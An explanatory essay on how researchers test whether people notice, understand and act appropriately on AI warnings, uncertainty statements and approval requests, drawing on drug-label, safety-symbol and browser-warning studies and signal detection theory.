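# Measuring whether people understand AI warnings and uncertainty signals

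## What does it mean to understand a warning from an AI system?

AI systems make mistakes, and users often cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one by looking at it. Developers therefore design their systems to tell people when to be careful. A chatbot may display a notice that it can be wrong, write that it is unsure, or decline to answer. A program that works on someone's computer may ask for approval before deleting a file. Researchers studying whether people understand these messages have borrowed many of their methods from earlier work on product labels, browser warnings and hospital alerts. Their findings depend heavily on what they count as understanding, because noticing a message, grasping its meaning, following it and benefiting from it are separate outcomes, and one does not guarantee the next.

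### The kinds of signal

A "signal" here is any message from an AI system that tells a person to be careful. The most familiar kind is the general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes such warnings as common in products built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is a longer warning of the same type. In it, OpenAI lists typical errors, cautions that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer, and asks users to check important information.

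A confidence statement concerns a single answer, such as "I'm fairly sure the museum closes on Mondays." In a refusal, the system declines a request for any reason, as when a chatbot will not explain how to open a neighbour's lock. In an abstention, the system withholds an answer because the answer might be poor, as when it says it cannot identify a mushroom from a blurry photograph. In an escalation, the system passes the decision to a person. For example, a tax assistant sends its user to an accountant, or a coding agent (a system that carries out programming tasks by itself) asks permission before running a command that would delete a folder.

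Refusals and abstentions can look identical to users. Users should infer from an abstention that the system may not know the answer, but a refusal gives them no reason to think so. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, treats the two separately. It describes expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the damage from errors, and it requires a refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can, for certain categories of harmful instruction.

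Signals reach both users, who rely on the system for a task of their own, and overseers, who must check or approve what it does. One person is often both. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug is a user, but becomes an overseer when they have to approve a command before the agent can run it.

Signals also differ in how hard they are to ignore. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor places computer messages on a scale from passive to active. Passive messages appear on the screen for users to notice or ignore, while the most active ones block users' work until they respond. A notice under the chat box is near the passive end, and a request for approval is near the active end.

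### From source to behaviour

Warning researchers have a standard model of how a message changes what someone does, the communication-human information processing model (C-HIP), which Wogalter, DeJoy and Laughery set out in 1999. A source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. According to Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue*, the receiver's processing then runs through attention, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation, and may end in behaviour. Processing continues only if nothing blocks it. Siswandari and Xiong (2015), in *Eye movements and brain oscillations to symbolic safety signs with different comprehensibility*, call such a block a "bottleneck".

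People who never saw a warning, people who misread it and people who disbelieved it may all do the same thing. A researcher who measures only the last stage of the model may therefore be unable to tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires a separate observation for each stage.

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how many millilitres of a liquid painkiller to give his four-year-old. The chatbot gives a figure but adds that it is unsure, because the medicine comes in different strengths, and that he should check the label or ask a pharmacist.

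The source is whoever originates the message, and a chatbot's messages have more than one. The company wrote the notice at the bottom of the screen, but the model generated the sentence about the dose. A product label has an author who meant something by it, and *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) defines comprehension as agreement with that intended meaning. A generated sentence must also be judged by how often the doses that carry it turn out to be wrong. If the model attaches the same doubt to every dose, the father can understand the sentence completely and still not learn whether this dose is more likely to be wrong than any other. A tester can detect this failure without observing the father, by putting several hundred dose questions to the chatbot, having a pharmacist mark the answers, and checking whether the doubts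 accompany the wrong answers.

The channel includes both the medium that carries the message and the sense that receives it. If the father is using a kitchen speaker and the app reads out only the first sentence, he never hears the doubt expressed after it. Cranor, who adapted C-HIP to computer security, uses "interference" for anything that keeps a message from arriving as the sender intended, including technical failures and deliberate attacks. Comparing a recording of what the speaker played with what the model wrote would reveal the fault.

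Attention has two parts. The father must first turn to the message (attention switch) and then stay with it long enough to take it in (attention maintenance). His eyes may go straight to the number and stop there, or he may read "I'm not sure" and skip the part about strengths. An eye tracker can detect either failure. Sundar, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Age-Related Differences in Information Processing Behaviors When Viewing Prescription Drug Labels*, used one while people handled medicine vials with warning stickers, and later tested whether the same people recognised the stickers. The recognition test is useful because a person can look at a line of text without taking it in. People who have seen the same notice many times also tend to stop noticing it, an effect psychologists call habituation.

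If the father comprehends the warning, he should know where the risk comes from (the chatbot has no information about which bottle he has), roughly how large it is, how far it extends, and what to do about it. Here the doubt is about the number of millilitres, not about whether the drug suits children at all. Wogalter and colleagues break a good warning into four parts that roughly match these needs: a signal word such as "caution" to catch the eye, a description of the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. By that standard, "AI can make mistakes" describes the hazard only vaguely and leaves out the other three parts. The chatbot's sentence about the dose is better, though it omits what an overdose would do.

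He could still misread it by taking "unsure" as mere politeness or thinking the drug itself is in question. To find out, we can ask him to explain in his own words, before he acts, what is uncertain and what he should check. Cranor adds that a person can understand that some action is necessary and still not know which steps to take. She lists knowing the steps as a separate item, "knowledge acquisition".

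The next stage is beliefs and attitudes. *Using C-HIP to Understand NWS WEA Warning Response* (English, 2016), a thesis on severe-weather alerts to mobile phones, describes the receiver at this stage as comparing the message with what they already believe. An effective message changes beliefs that conflict with it. The father may understand the chatbot perfectly and still think it overcautious, because its last three answers were fine or because he assumes the company adds such warnings to avoid lawsuits. To distinguish this from a failure of comprehension, a researcher can ask him what the chatbot told him about the dose and how likely he thinks it is that the dose is wrong. If he reports the warning correctly but thinks an error is very unlikely, the warning was blocked at the belief stage. This may not be a failure, since he is right to discount the warning if the chatbot does hedge too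 readily.

In English's account, people are motivated to comply with a warning when complying seems to have smaller downsides than not complying. A father may not check the label if it is two in the morning, his child is crying, the bottle is in the car and the pharmacy is shut. An interview might reveal this, but a better test is to vary the effort required. If fathers who have the label in front of them check it, and fathers who must fetch it do not, the effort deterred the second group.

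Cranor adds capability as a component, since a person may want to check but be unable to. The label may give the dose in milligrams per kilogram, which the father does not know how to convert to millilitres. Zhou and colleagues raise the same difficulty for health questions generally, where people may lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer, so their real decision may be whether to ask a chatbot at all. A researcher can test capability by handing the father the label and asking him for the dose.

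Finally, a parent can get every earlier step right and still give the wrong dose, by reading the line for the wrong age or measuring with a kitchen spoon. Only checking the amount in the spoon would reveal the error, and no ethical experiment lets parents give children wrong doses. Wogalter and colleagues accept that observing real compliance is often too costly or dangerous, and that researchers then ask people what they intend to do. Intention is only a stand-in for behaviour. *Do Pictograms on Medication Packages Cause People to Consult Package Inserts Less Often?* also distinguishes between saying that one would consult the leaflet and consulting it.

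People don't always go through these stages in order. English describes feedback loops from each stage to all the earlier ones, and Cranor warns against reading her own framework as strictly linear. A father who already thinks chatbots are overcautious will not read to the end of the sentence, so his belief causes what looks like a lapse of attention. Surroundings also influence a warning, and Mayhorn and Wogalter list poor lighting, other text on the label and the involvement of other people. A partner who calls out "that's what we gave her last time" may settle the question before the chatbot's stated uncertainty has any effect.

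The same chain applies to an overseer, with different weak points. A request for approval that halts all work will usually get attention. Comprehension is harder, because the programmer must work out what the command would delete. The programmer may also be motivated to approve the request regardless, since approving takes one click and work is stopped until they respond.

### Doubting, checking and relying

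C-HIP was developed for hazards that are always present. Bleach burns anyone who splashes it in their eyes, so compliance is a sensible measure of whether its label works. A chatbot's answer, however, may be correct. Checking a correct dose against the medicine's label wastes only a minute, but a person who discards it because a notice mentioned mistakes loses a useful answer. Following the signal, which researchers call adherence, is therefore a weaker measure of success than it is with bleach, and what the person does with the answer needs to be described separately.

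*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance. The paper is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, in AI systems that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the response against at least one other source. Reliance is letting the response affect one's decision. The paper divides verification further, because a person can attempt it and still miss the error.

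Blanchard and colleagues distinguish output-based skepticism, which arises from the answer itself, from category-based skepticism, which arises from the answer's subject. The father may doubt the dose because it is double what he remembers, which is output-based. Or he may doubt any dose, however reasonable it looks, because he knows that chatbots are prone to mistakes with numbers, which is category-based. A statement of uncertainty attached to one figure encourages output-based skepticism, while a notice that medical doses in particular need checking would encourage category-based skepticism.

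None of these steps guarantees the next. The father can doubt the figure but use it anyway because he has nothing better, or he can reject it without checking anything. He can also check it against the label of a stronger syrup, find that the numbers agree, and go ahead with more confidence than before. This last case is the worst because the child still gets the wrong dose even though the signal had every effect its designers hoped for.

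A researcher who records one step therefore cannot infer the others from it. Each observation in the table has an obvious interpretation and at least one alternative.

| What the researcher records | The tempting inference | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The father gives a safe dose | The signal made him check | The chatbot's figure was right, or he knew the dose already |
| He does not use the chatbot's figure | He found an error | He distrusts chatbots and would have rejected a correct figure too |
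| He opens the label | He verified the dose | He read the wrong line, or the label of another strength |
| He says the notice made him more careful | He was skeptical of this answer | He was wary of AI in general and accepted this figure without a thought |
| He is satisfied with the answer | The answer served him well | It was fluent and quick |

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring skepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately, because most studies record only reliance and leave the earlier steps to be inferred. They consider satisfaction and self-reported confidence poor substitutes for any of these measures. Traces of behaviour, such as which sources a person opened and whether they revised their answer, give more direct evidence of the process.

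Trust is not the same as understanding either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Under the definition they adopt, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Agreement with the AI does not establish this, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system will score well without exercising any judgement, and this becomes apparent only when the system is wrong.

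### Words for counting right and wrong signals

One case of a father with a bottle cannot show whether a signal is any good. That requires many cases and a few terms for counting them.

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event a signal warns of occurs. Here, it is the share of all the chatbot's dose answers that are wrong. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that carry one. A chatbot that expressed doubt about every dose would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%. These two rates also apply to people. For a programmer who approves an agent's commands, the hit rate is the share of dangerous commands the programmer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless commands the programmer stops.

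The father wants to know how likely this dose is to be wrong given that the chatbot has expressed doubt about it, and neither rate measures that. The share of warnings that are right is called the positive predictive value, and it depends on both rates and on the base rate of errors. When errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most warnings are about correct answers, so a person who has learned to dismiss them may be responding to experience rather than misunderstanding them.

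Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A chatbot is well calibrated if about seventy in a hundred of the answers it calls seventy per cent certain are right. People's impressions of how likely an answer is to be right can also be well or badly calibrated, and the father's impression may differ from the chatbot's stated figure. Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that is right nine times in ten and labels every answer "ninety per cent sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its labels don't help the father decide which doses to check.

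## How can comprehension be tested separately from obedience?

To test comprehension separately from behaviour, a tester has to ask people what a warning means. Several fields have done this for decades and developed their own questions, scoring rules and pass marks. US regulators of non-prescription medicines have developed this testing especially far, because someone who buys a drug off the shelf may have only the label to rely on.

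### Testing a drug label

Before a prescription drug can be sold over the counter in the United States, its manufacturer often has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that ordinary buyers can use it safely. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) describes the studies manufacturers run to show this. In a label comprehension study, people read the proposed label and answer questions about it. In a self-selection study, they decide whether the drug is suitable for them, given their own health. In an actual-use study, they buy the drug and take it home, and researchers record how they use it.

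A comprehension study isolates understanding by removing most other obstacles. Participants sit in a well-lit place and can see the label while they answer, so their answers depend little on attention or memory. The FDA's guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), suggests questions about invented people. One example gives a boy's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons of the drug his mother should give him. Participants have to find the right line and apply it, but they have no sick child to treat, no time pressure and no reason to disobey. The guidance rules out questions about what participants would do themselves, and it warns that comprehension scores do not predict behaviour.

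Before the study starts, the manufacturer chooses the most important messages and sets a target for each. There is no universal pass mark, and the target should be higher when a misunderstanding could do more harm. The FDA recommends counting a message as understood only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates compatible with the sample), and not just the score itself, is above the target.

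The agency applied these rules to its own label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. For the *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, interviewers questioned 710 people, including opioid users, their friends and family, and teenagers. The targets for correct answers were 90% on calling 911 immediately after the first dose, 85% on the other steps of the rescue, and 80% on recognising an overdose and knowing what the drug treats. On calling 911, 641 people (90.3%) gave an acceptable answer, but the message failed because the confidence interval (87.9% to 92.4%) extended below the target. Of the 69 who got it wrong, 44 did mention calling, but only after waiting or depending on whether the person woke up, a mistake that a yes-or-no question about whether to call would have missed.

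The FDA accepted the label anyway. It argued that the scoring had been strict and that some of the 69 had mentioned 911 in answer to other questions. It also advised manufacturers to look for better wording. Accepting the label may have been the right decision during an overdose epidemic, but a target protects people less if the tester can waive it after seeing the result.

Label studies include people with low literacy because federal rules require labels that people "of low comprehension" are likely to understand, and because an average can hide their difficulties. The guidance therefore asks manufacturers to include enough of them to examine as a group, and to identify them with a short reading test, because years of schooling are a poor guide to reading ability. In the naloxone study, they made up a third of the sample, and 81.4% of them gave an acceptable answer about calling 911, compared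 with 94.7% of the others. If the FDA had interviewed only people with normal literacy, the lower end of the interval would have been 92.3% and the message would have passed.

A self-selection study is a harder test than a comprehension study, where a participant may only have to know that John, who has diabetes, should not take a drug. In a self-selection study, the participant has diabetes and must connect the warning on the label with their own condition. According to the FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013), the interviewer should begin with "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" and then ask for the reason. Questions about medical history come afterwards, since asking about diabetes first would point the participant to the relevant warning.

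The result depends on which people the tester counts. Suppose a drug is suitable for 90 people out of 100, and all 100 decide to take it. Then 90% of the whole group chose correctly, but none of the ten people for whom the drug is unsuitable did. The FDA allows manufacturers to use either figure as the main result, or the share of correct choices among those who chose the drug, as long as they decide which before the study begins.

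People can score well on individual statements and still make very poor decisions. Catlin and Brass report that about 90% of participants understood individual warnings on a proposed label for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. In an actual-use study of the same drug, 209 people believed they could start taking it immediately, but FDA reviewers found that only three of them were correct on every criterion on the label, which included age, cholesterol level, medical history and other medicines. Some of this gap is expected, because a person with an independent 90% chance of getting each of six requirements right will get all six right only 53% of the time. Most of the gap remains unexplained, though some participants presumably did not know their own cholesterol figures or treated the criteria as advice. The 209 also exclude everyone who rightly decided not to start, and Catlin and Brass caution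 that small departures from a label are often harmless.

Actual-use studies come closest to observing obedience. Brass describes one for the weight-loss drug orlistat in *Using clinical research to inform regulatory decisions for OTC drugs*. Participants shopped at a mock pharmacy, and of 681 eligible people, 543 said the drug was appropriate for them but only 262 bought it. This gap helps explain why the FDA does not accept a purchase as evidence of self-selection, since people also decide on price or buy for someone else at home. Among the 237 who used the drug and reported back, more than 95% took it with meals as directed, but fewer than half took the recommended multivitamin as directed. A single figure for "compliance" would have hidden this difference between the two instructions.

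*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of regulated drug information. Standard layouts and user testing were generally associated with better comprehension, but none of the studies directly showed fewer medication errors or less harm to patients.

### Symbols and dangerous misreadings

Tests of safety symbols count dangerous misreadings as well as correct answers. According to the 1991 *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol*, the draft of the American standard ANSI Z535.3 called for at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions". These are misreadings that could lead someone into harm, typically because the person takes the symbol to mean the opposite of what its designer intended.

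The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) accepts a lower share of correct answers. Its standard ISO 9186 describes how to run the test, and *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* attributes the usual pass mark of 67% to another standard, ISO 3864. In that study, 13 signs reached 67%, but only five of those reached 85%. Just 22.5% of the workers understood the sign for toxic material.

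A count of correct answers cannot replace the limit on critical confusions. Suppose 85% of people understand each of two signs. The other 15% have no idea what the first sign means, but they think the second marks a safe place to stand. Only the second sign would send people towards the hazard. Both signs have the same share of correct answers, so the limit on critical confusions is needed to reject the second.

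Shiffman, Cotton and colleagues (2016), in *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines*, show how a tester can score these errors. The icons were meant to help people notice acetaminophen (paracetamol) in different products and so avoid a double dose. The researchers worried that people might think products with the same icon were safe to combine. They asked 300 adults to write down what each icon meant and what they would do in response. Three experts then read the answers without knowing which icon each referred to, and an answer counted as a critical confusion if two of them judged it likely to lead to harm. When the icons appeared on a readable label, the experts found no critical confusions, but only 58.5% to 76.4% of participants, depending on the icon, said that it stood for acetaminophen. Every icon would therefore have met the ANSI criterion for critical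 confusions but not the one for correct answers.

### A warning that people obeyed without understanding

Browser researchers have measured comprehension and obedience for the same warning. When someone opens a secure website, the browser encrypts the connection and checks the server's identity. If the check fails, the browser stops and displays an SSL warning, named after the encryption protocol, and the user must turn back or proceed. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a better warning for Google Chrome.

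They began by defining three things a user should understand. The threat comes from an attacker on the network between the user and the website, so the user should consider whether to trust the network, such as a café's wifi, rather than the site. The attack puts the user's data on that site at risk, including anything already stored there, but not the files on their computer. Finally, many warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured sites, but banks seldom misconfigure theirs, so a warning on a bank's page is more likely to be real.

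The old Chrome warning text referred to certificates and credentials. The new text was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence about attackers who might be stealing information such as passwords or messages. The researchers tested both texts, and those of three other browsers, on visitors to news sites and similar pages, who answered one question in exchange for free access. They collected 7,537 responses, about 300 for each combination of text and question.

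The question about the source of the threat was "What might happen if you ignored this error while checking your email?" Respondents chose between a hacker reading their email, which was correct, and their computer getting malware. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. The four older texts all scored below 40%, so something about those warnings, or about what people already believed, led them to think of malware. The new text raised correct answers from 37.7% to 49.2%, which made that mistake less common but was still no better than guessing.

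The new Chrome text did not improve respondents' understanding of which data was at risk. For a warning on Bank of America's website, the correct answer was that a hacker could see their bank statements, and 18% chose it with each version of the text. With the new text, 65% chose "All of the above", which included documents on their own computer and photos their friends had posted. For Facebook, the correct answer was the photos, which 12% chose, while 75% chose "All of the above".

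The results on false alarms look better. With every warning text, people rated an attack as more likely when paying bills online than when watching films, and Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that people can judge when a warning is likely to be false. But this evidence is weak, because anyone who thinks hackers mostly target bank accounts would give the same answers without knowing that a misconfigured site can trigger a false warning.

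The researchers then ran a field experiment on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in the summer of 2014. Users turned back 30.9% of the time with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old design, and 58.3% with the new text in a new design. The new design had a bright blue button for turning back and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design". After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence among users who shared their statistics rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone cannot explain the change.

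These figures describe browsers that are more than a decade old, but they still demonstrate that a rise in adherence is not evidence of a rise in comprehension. Adherence nearly doubled, almost entirely because of a button and a hidden link, while most people still misunderstood what the warning was about. The increase also doesn't show how many people the warning protected, because the researchers could not tell which warnings were about real attacks. Some of the extra users who turned back escaped an eavesdropper, and others gave up on a harmless site. A few may have missed the link, a problem the researchers could monitor only through complaints to Chrome's help centre. The study also can't show whether the people who understood the warning were the ones who obeyed it, because the survey and the experiment had different participants.

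Felt and colleagues call the comprehension results a failure. They had preferred comprehension from the start and kept adherence as a fallback. They reasoned that a confused user still has to do something, and that proceeding can lead to credit-card fraud or, for a dissident, to prison. This argument is reasonable when turning back does little harm and the designer knows which choice is safer, but a chatbot's designer often cannot know that. A user who follows a blue button also learns nothing that would help with a warning that lacks one, and would follow the button just as readily if the designer had put it on the wrong choice.

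### What each kind of question gets wrong

The format of a question can change a comprehension score more than any rewording of the warning. Multiple choice is cheap and quick to mark, but people can guess, and the options may suggest answers they would not have thought of. The FDA advises using it sparingly and always including "I don't know". It also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option, because people who are unsure will pick it as the respectable answer. "All of the above" may have had a similar appeal in the Chrome survey, which would explain some of the apparent overestimation. A yes-or-no question is worse unless the tester follows it with "Why did you say that?", because people have a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

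Open questions remove the answer options, but people write too little. Brantley (2005), in *Oral and Written Symbol Comprehension Testing*, had 100 people interpret 31 safety symbols, and required a correct answer to cover both the hazard and what to do about it. Participants who gave only their first answers were right 61.6% of the time, which fails the ISO mark. Those who also got follow-up questions at the end were right 84.1% of the time, which passes it. Many people had known what to do but had not thought to mention it. The higher figure is probably too high, though, because the experimenter followed up only on incomplete or wrong answers, which gave participants a hint and left lucky guesses unchecked. People also looked harder at the symbols once they were questioned, which they might not do on a factory floor. In a few cases the follow-up made a partly correct answer worse, perhaps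 because participants felt obliged to say something.

In teach-back, a method from medical consultations, people explain the message in their own words as if they were instructing someone else. The naloxone interviews opened with a similar task, in which participants imagined using the drug on a friend and talked through what they would do. Barbara Cohen of the FDA told Oakes (2020), in *FDA’s Cohen on OTC naloxone labeling study*, that the interviews used this format because ordinary scenario questions could not properly test whether people knew the steps and their order. Teach-back shows how people organise a message, but it favours articulate people, and someone holding the label can recite it without understanding it. People also leave out things they know. Of the 69 who went wrong on calling 911 in the walkthrough, 17 mentioned it when answering a later question about repeat doses.

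Someone has to mark open-ended answers, and the score can depend heavily on the marking rules. Asked what naloxone is for, 96.5% of participants passed when the FDA counted "acceptable" answers, but only 60.1% gave a strictly correct one. A tester who writes the rules after reading the answers can therefore change the score substantially.

Scenarios test whether people can use what they have read, which is usually what matters. Their weakness is that the cautious answer tends to be right. Brass describes a study of the heartburn drug omeprazole in which participants imagined taking phenytoin, an epilepsy drug that the label warned against combining with omeprazole. 90% correctly said that they would avoid omeprazole or ask a doctor. When the scenario named Prozac, which the label did not mention, more than half still gave the same reply. Much of the 90% may therefore reflect a general habit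 of giving safe answers in tests.

If caution is always the correct answer, a comprehension test can't separate understanding from obedience, because a person who understands nothing but defers to every warning will get full marks. The remedy is to include scenarios in which the message gives no reason for caution and see whether people's answers change.

### A sample test for one AI message

Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for a two-week trip. The chatbot says she does not, cites a page on the embassy's website and adds, "I could not verify this source."

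Before writing any questions, the tester has to establish what the sentence is supposed to mean. If the developer's system adds the sentence whenever it fails to open a page it cites, the page may not exist or may contain a different rule, but the answer could still be correct. The doubt is then about this one source, and Maria should check the rule elsewhere before relying on it. The sentence contains no instruction, so readers have to work out for themselves that they should check.

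Participants see the whole answer and can reread it at any time. The answer also says that Maria's passport must be valid for six months and cites a government page that the chatbot did open.

| Question | Correct answer | Mistaken but cautious | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does the last sentence mean?" Then, whatever the reply: "Can you tell me more?" | The chatbot has not confirmed that the embassy page exists or contains the rule. The rule may still be right. | "The rule is wrong." | "It read the page and the rule is there." |
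| "Does that sentence apply to the passport rule? Why do you say that?" | No, it is only about the embassy page. | "Yes, none of the answer can be trusted." | "No, and if the passport rule is right, the visa rule must be too." |
| "Maria flies on Friday. What should she do about the visa?" | Look up the rule on an official site, or ask the embassy. | "Apply for a visa anyway." | "Nothing, because the embassy is an official source." Or: "Ask the chatbot if it is sure." |

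Asking the chatbot again counts as dangerous because its reply is not an independent source, however confident it sounds. Everyone gets the follow-up to the first question, including those who answered correctly, so getting it does not reveal that an answer was wrong.

The question about Friday's flight needs a control for the same reason the omeprazole scenario does. A second group should see the same answer with the sentence "I opened this page and found the rule there." If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second would send Maria to the embassy, the original message accounts for only about ten percentage points of that caution.

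The tester should set a target for correct answers and a limit on dangerous ones before the first interview. The symbol criteria of 85% and 5% are a possible starting point, though messages about visas and drug doses should not have the same target. Which column an answer belongs in also depends on what the chatbot said. If it had told Maria that she did need a visa, the participant who concluded "the rule is wrong" would send her to the airport without one.

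## What is the right response to a signal, and how is it scored?

Maria, in the visa example, may understand what the chatbot failed to confirm and still have to decide whether looking up the rule is worth her time. It plainly is for a visa, but it may not be for a museum's opening hours. To score such decisions, researchers need a standard for when checking is worthwhile. They usually compare the effort of checking with the harm from the error it might prevent.

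### When a check is worth making

Suppose a check costs C and always finds an error if there is one, while an uncaught error costs L. The answer is wrong with probability p. Someone who checks pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't check pays L if the answer is wrong and nothing if it is right, which averages out at p × L. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or

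p > C / L

The rule comes from weather forecasting. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922. Forecast users decide whether to pay for protection against something like ice on the road. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. The user should then take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. At a forecast of 15%, most of these precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, but taking them is still right.

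The father with the painkiller can read the label in a minute, and an overdose could put his child in hospital. He should check the label even if only one dose in ten thousand is wrong, so the chatbot's uncertainty signal doesn't change what he should do.

Checks can miss errors. If a check finds an existing error with probability d, it saves d × p × L on average, and the threshold rises to C / (d × L). Missing half of all errors therefore doubles the threshold. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) extends this model to people who check AI drafts, who also choose how long to spend checking and pay to repair what they find. In this model, checking is not worthwhile below a certain error rate. Making checks cheaper lowers that rate, so fewer defects get through.

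Workers in this model act on the error rate they believe, which may differ from the true rate. A person who underestimates it, thinking that only one answer in a thousand is wrong, will skip worthwhile checks even if they weigh the tradeoffs perfectly. Measuring calibration error requires a separate comparison of people's estimates with the true rate.

### What a flag is worth

A flag on an answer is useful if it moves the probability of error across the threshold. How far it moves the probability depends on the base rate of errors (b), the flag's hit rate (h) and its false-alarm rate (f). A share b × h of all answers are wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f are correct and flagged. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is therefore

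b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

A hypothetical chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A flag marks 40 of the wrong answers (a hit rate of 80%) and 95 of the 950 correct ones (a false-alarm rate of 10%). So 40 of the 135 flagged answers are wrong (29.6%), compared with 10 of the 865 unflagged answers (about 1.2%).

If a check takes one minute and an uncaught error costs 20, the threshold is 5%. Flagged answers are well above it and unflagged ones well below, so the user should check only the flagged ones. If an error costs three minutes, the threshold is 33.3%, and even a flagged answer is not worth checking. The total cost of each policy, in minutes, confirms this:

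| Policy | An error costs 20 minutes | An error costs 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check every answer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Check only flagged answers | 335 | 165 |
| Check nothing | 1,000 | 150 |

A user who ignores every flag would score zero on adherence in both columns, but in the right-hand column ignoring every flag is the best choice available. Hospital override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

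This flag should change behaviour only when an error loses the user between about 3.4 and 86.5 minutes. Below that range they should check nothing, and above it they should check everything, flagged or not.

The range also shifts as the chatbot improves. Suppose only five answers in 1,000 are wrong and the flag's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same. The flag will then mark about four wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so its positive predictive value falls to about 4%. Users should then ignore it, even if an error would lose them 20 minutes. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value.

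### Separating ability from caution

One overseer may stop more dangerous commands than another by being better at recognising them or by being more willing to stop any command. Researchers can separate these explanations using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or ambiguous events.

The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong answers usually produce more evidence than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some correct answers look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The observer chooses a level of evidence and intervenes whenever a case exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the two ranges are. The response criterion, written c, measures where the observer has put the cut-off. With H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

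d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the observer intervenes equally often whether the answer is wrong or correct. A positive c means the observer is reluctant to intervene, and a negative c means the observer intervenes readily.

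The flag in the example has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. If its developer lowered the cut-off until c was −0.5, d′ would stay the same, so the flag would be no better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. It would mark 94% of wrong answers instead of 80%, but also 29% of correct answers instead of 10%.

The best cut-off depends on the base rate and on how serious each kind of mistake is. When each error wasted three minutes, ignoring the original flag was right, but only because of where the developer had put the cut-off. If the bell-curve assumption holds, raising c to about 1.06 would make the flag mark 25 of the 50 wrong answers and only 16 correct ones. Checking those 41 answers and accepting the remaining errors would take 116 minutes, compared with 150 for checking nothing. A single flag therefore can't suit every user, and a developer who knows the stakes could move the cut-off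 instead of blaming people for ignoring the flag.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work. It treats over-reliance as correcting too little for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as correcting too much, and it scores catching errors separately from leaving correct content alone. Scoring both requires a test that includes correct content as well as errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that a checker can catch every error by rejecting everything, unless false alarms are penalized or limited.

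Short tests are more likely to produce rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. An overseer who catches all four planted errors then gets a hit rate of 90%, while one who catches all 20 gets 97.6%. Two overseers' d′ may therefore differ partly because their tests differ in length.

Signal detection measures can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could use the AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who received recommendations needed less evidence to report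 a theme, and those with more task knowledge were no less affected.

This shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", may not have been harmful. Participants without AI were strongly inclined to say that no theme was present, so the recommendations may have moved them closer to the best cut-off. Participants who got only a recommendation were also faster, taking 29 seconds per puzzle compared with 49 for those who explored the evidence. Whether the shift did more harm than good depends on how serious each type of error would be, and errors in the puzzles had no real consequences.

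### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

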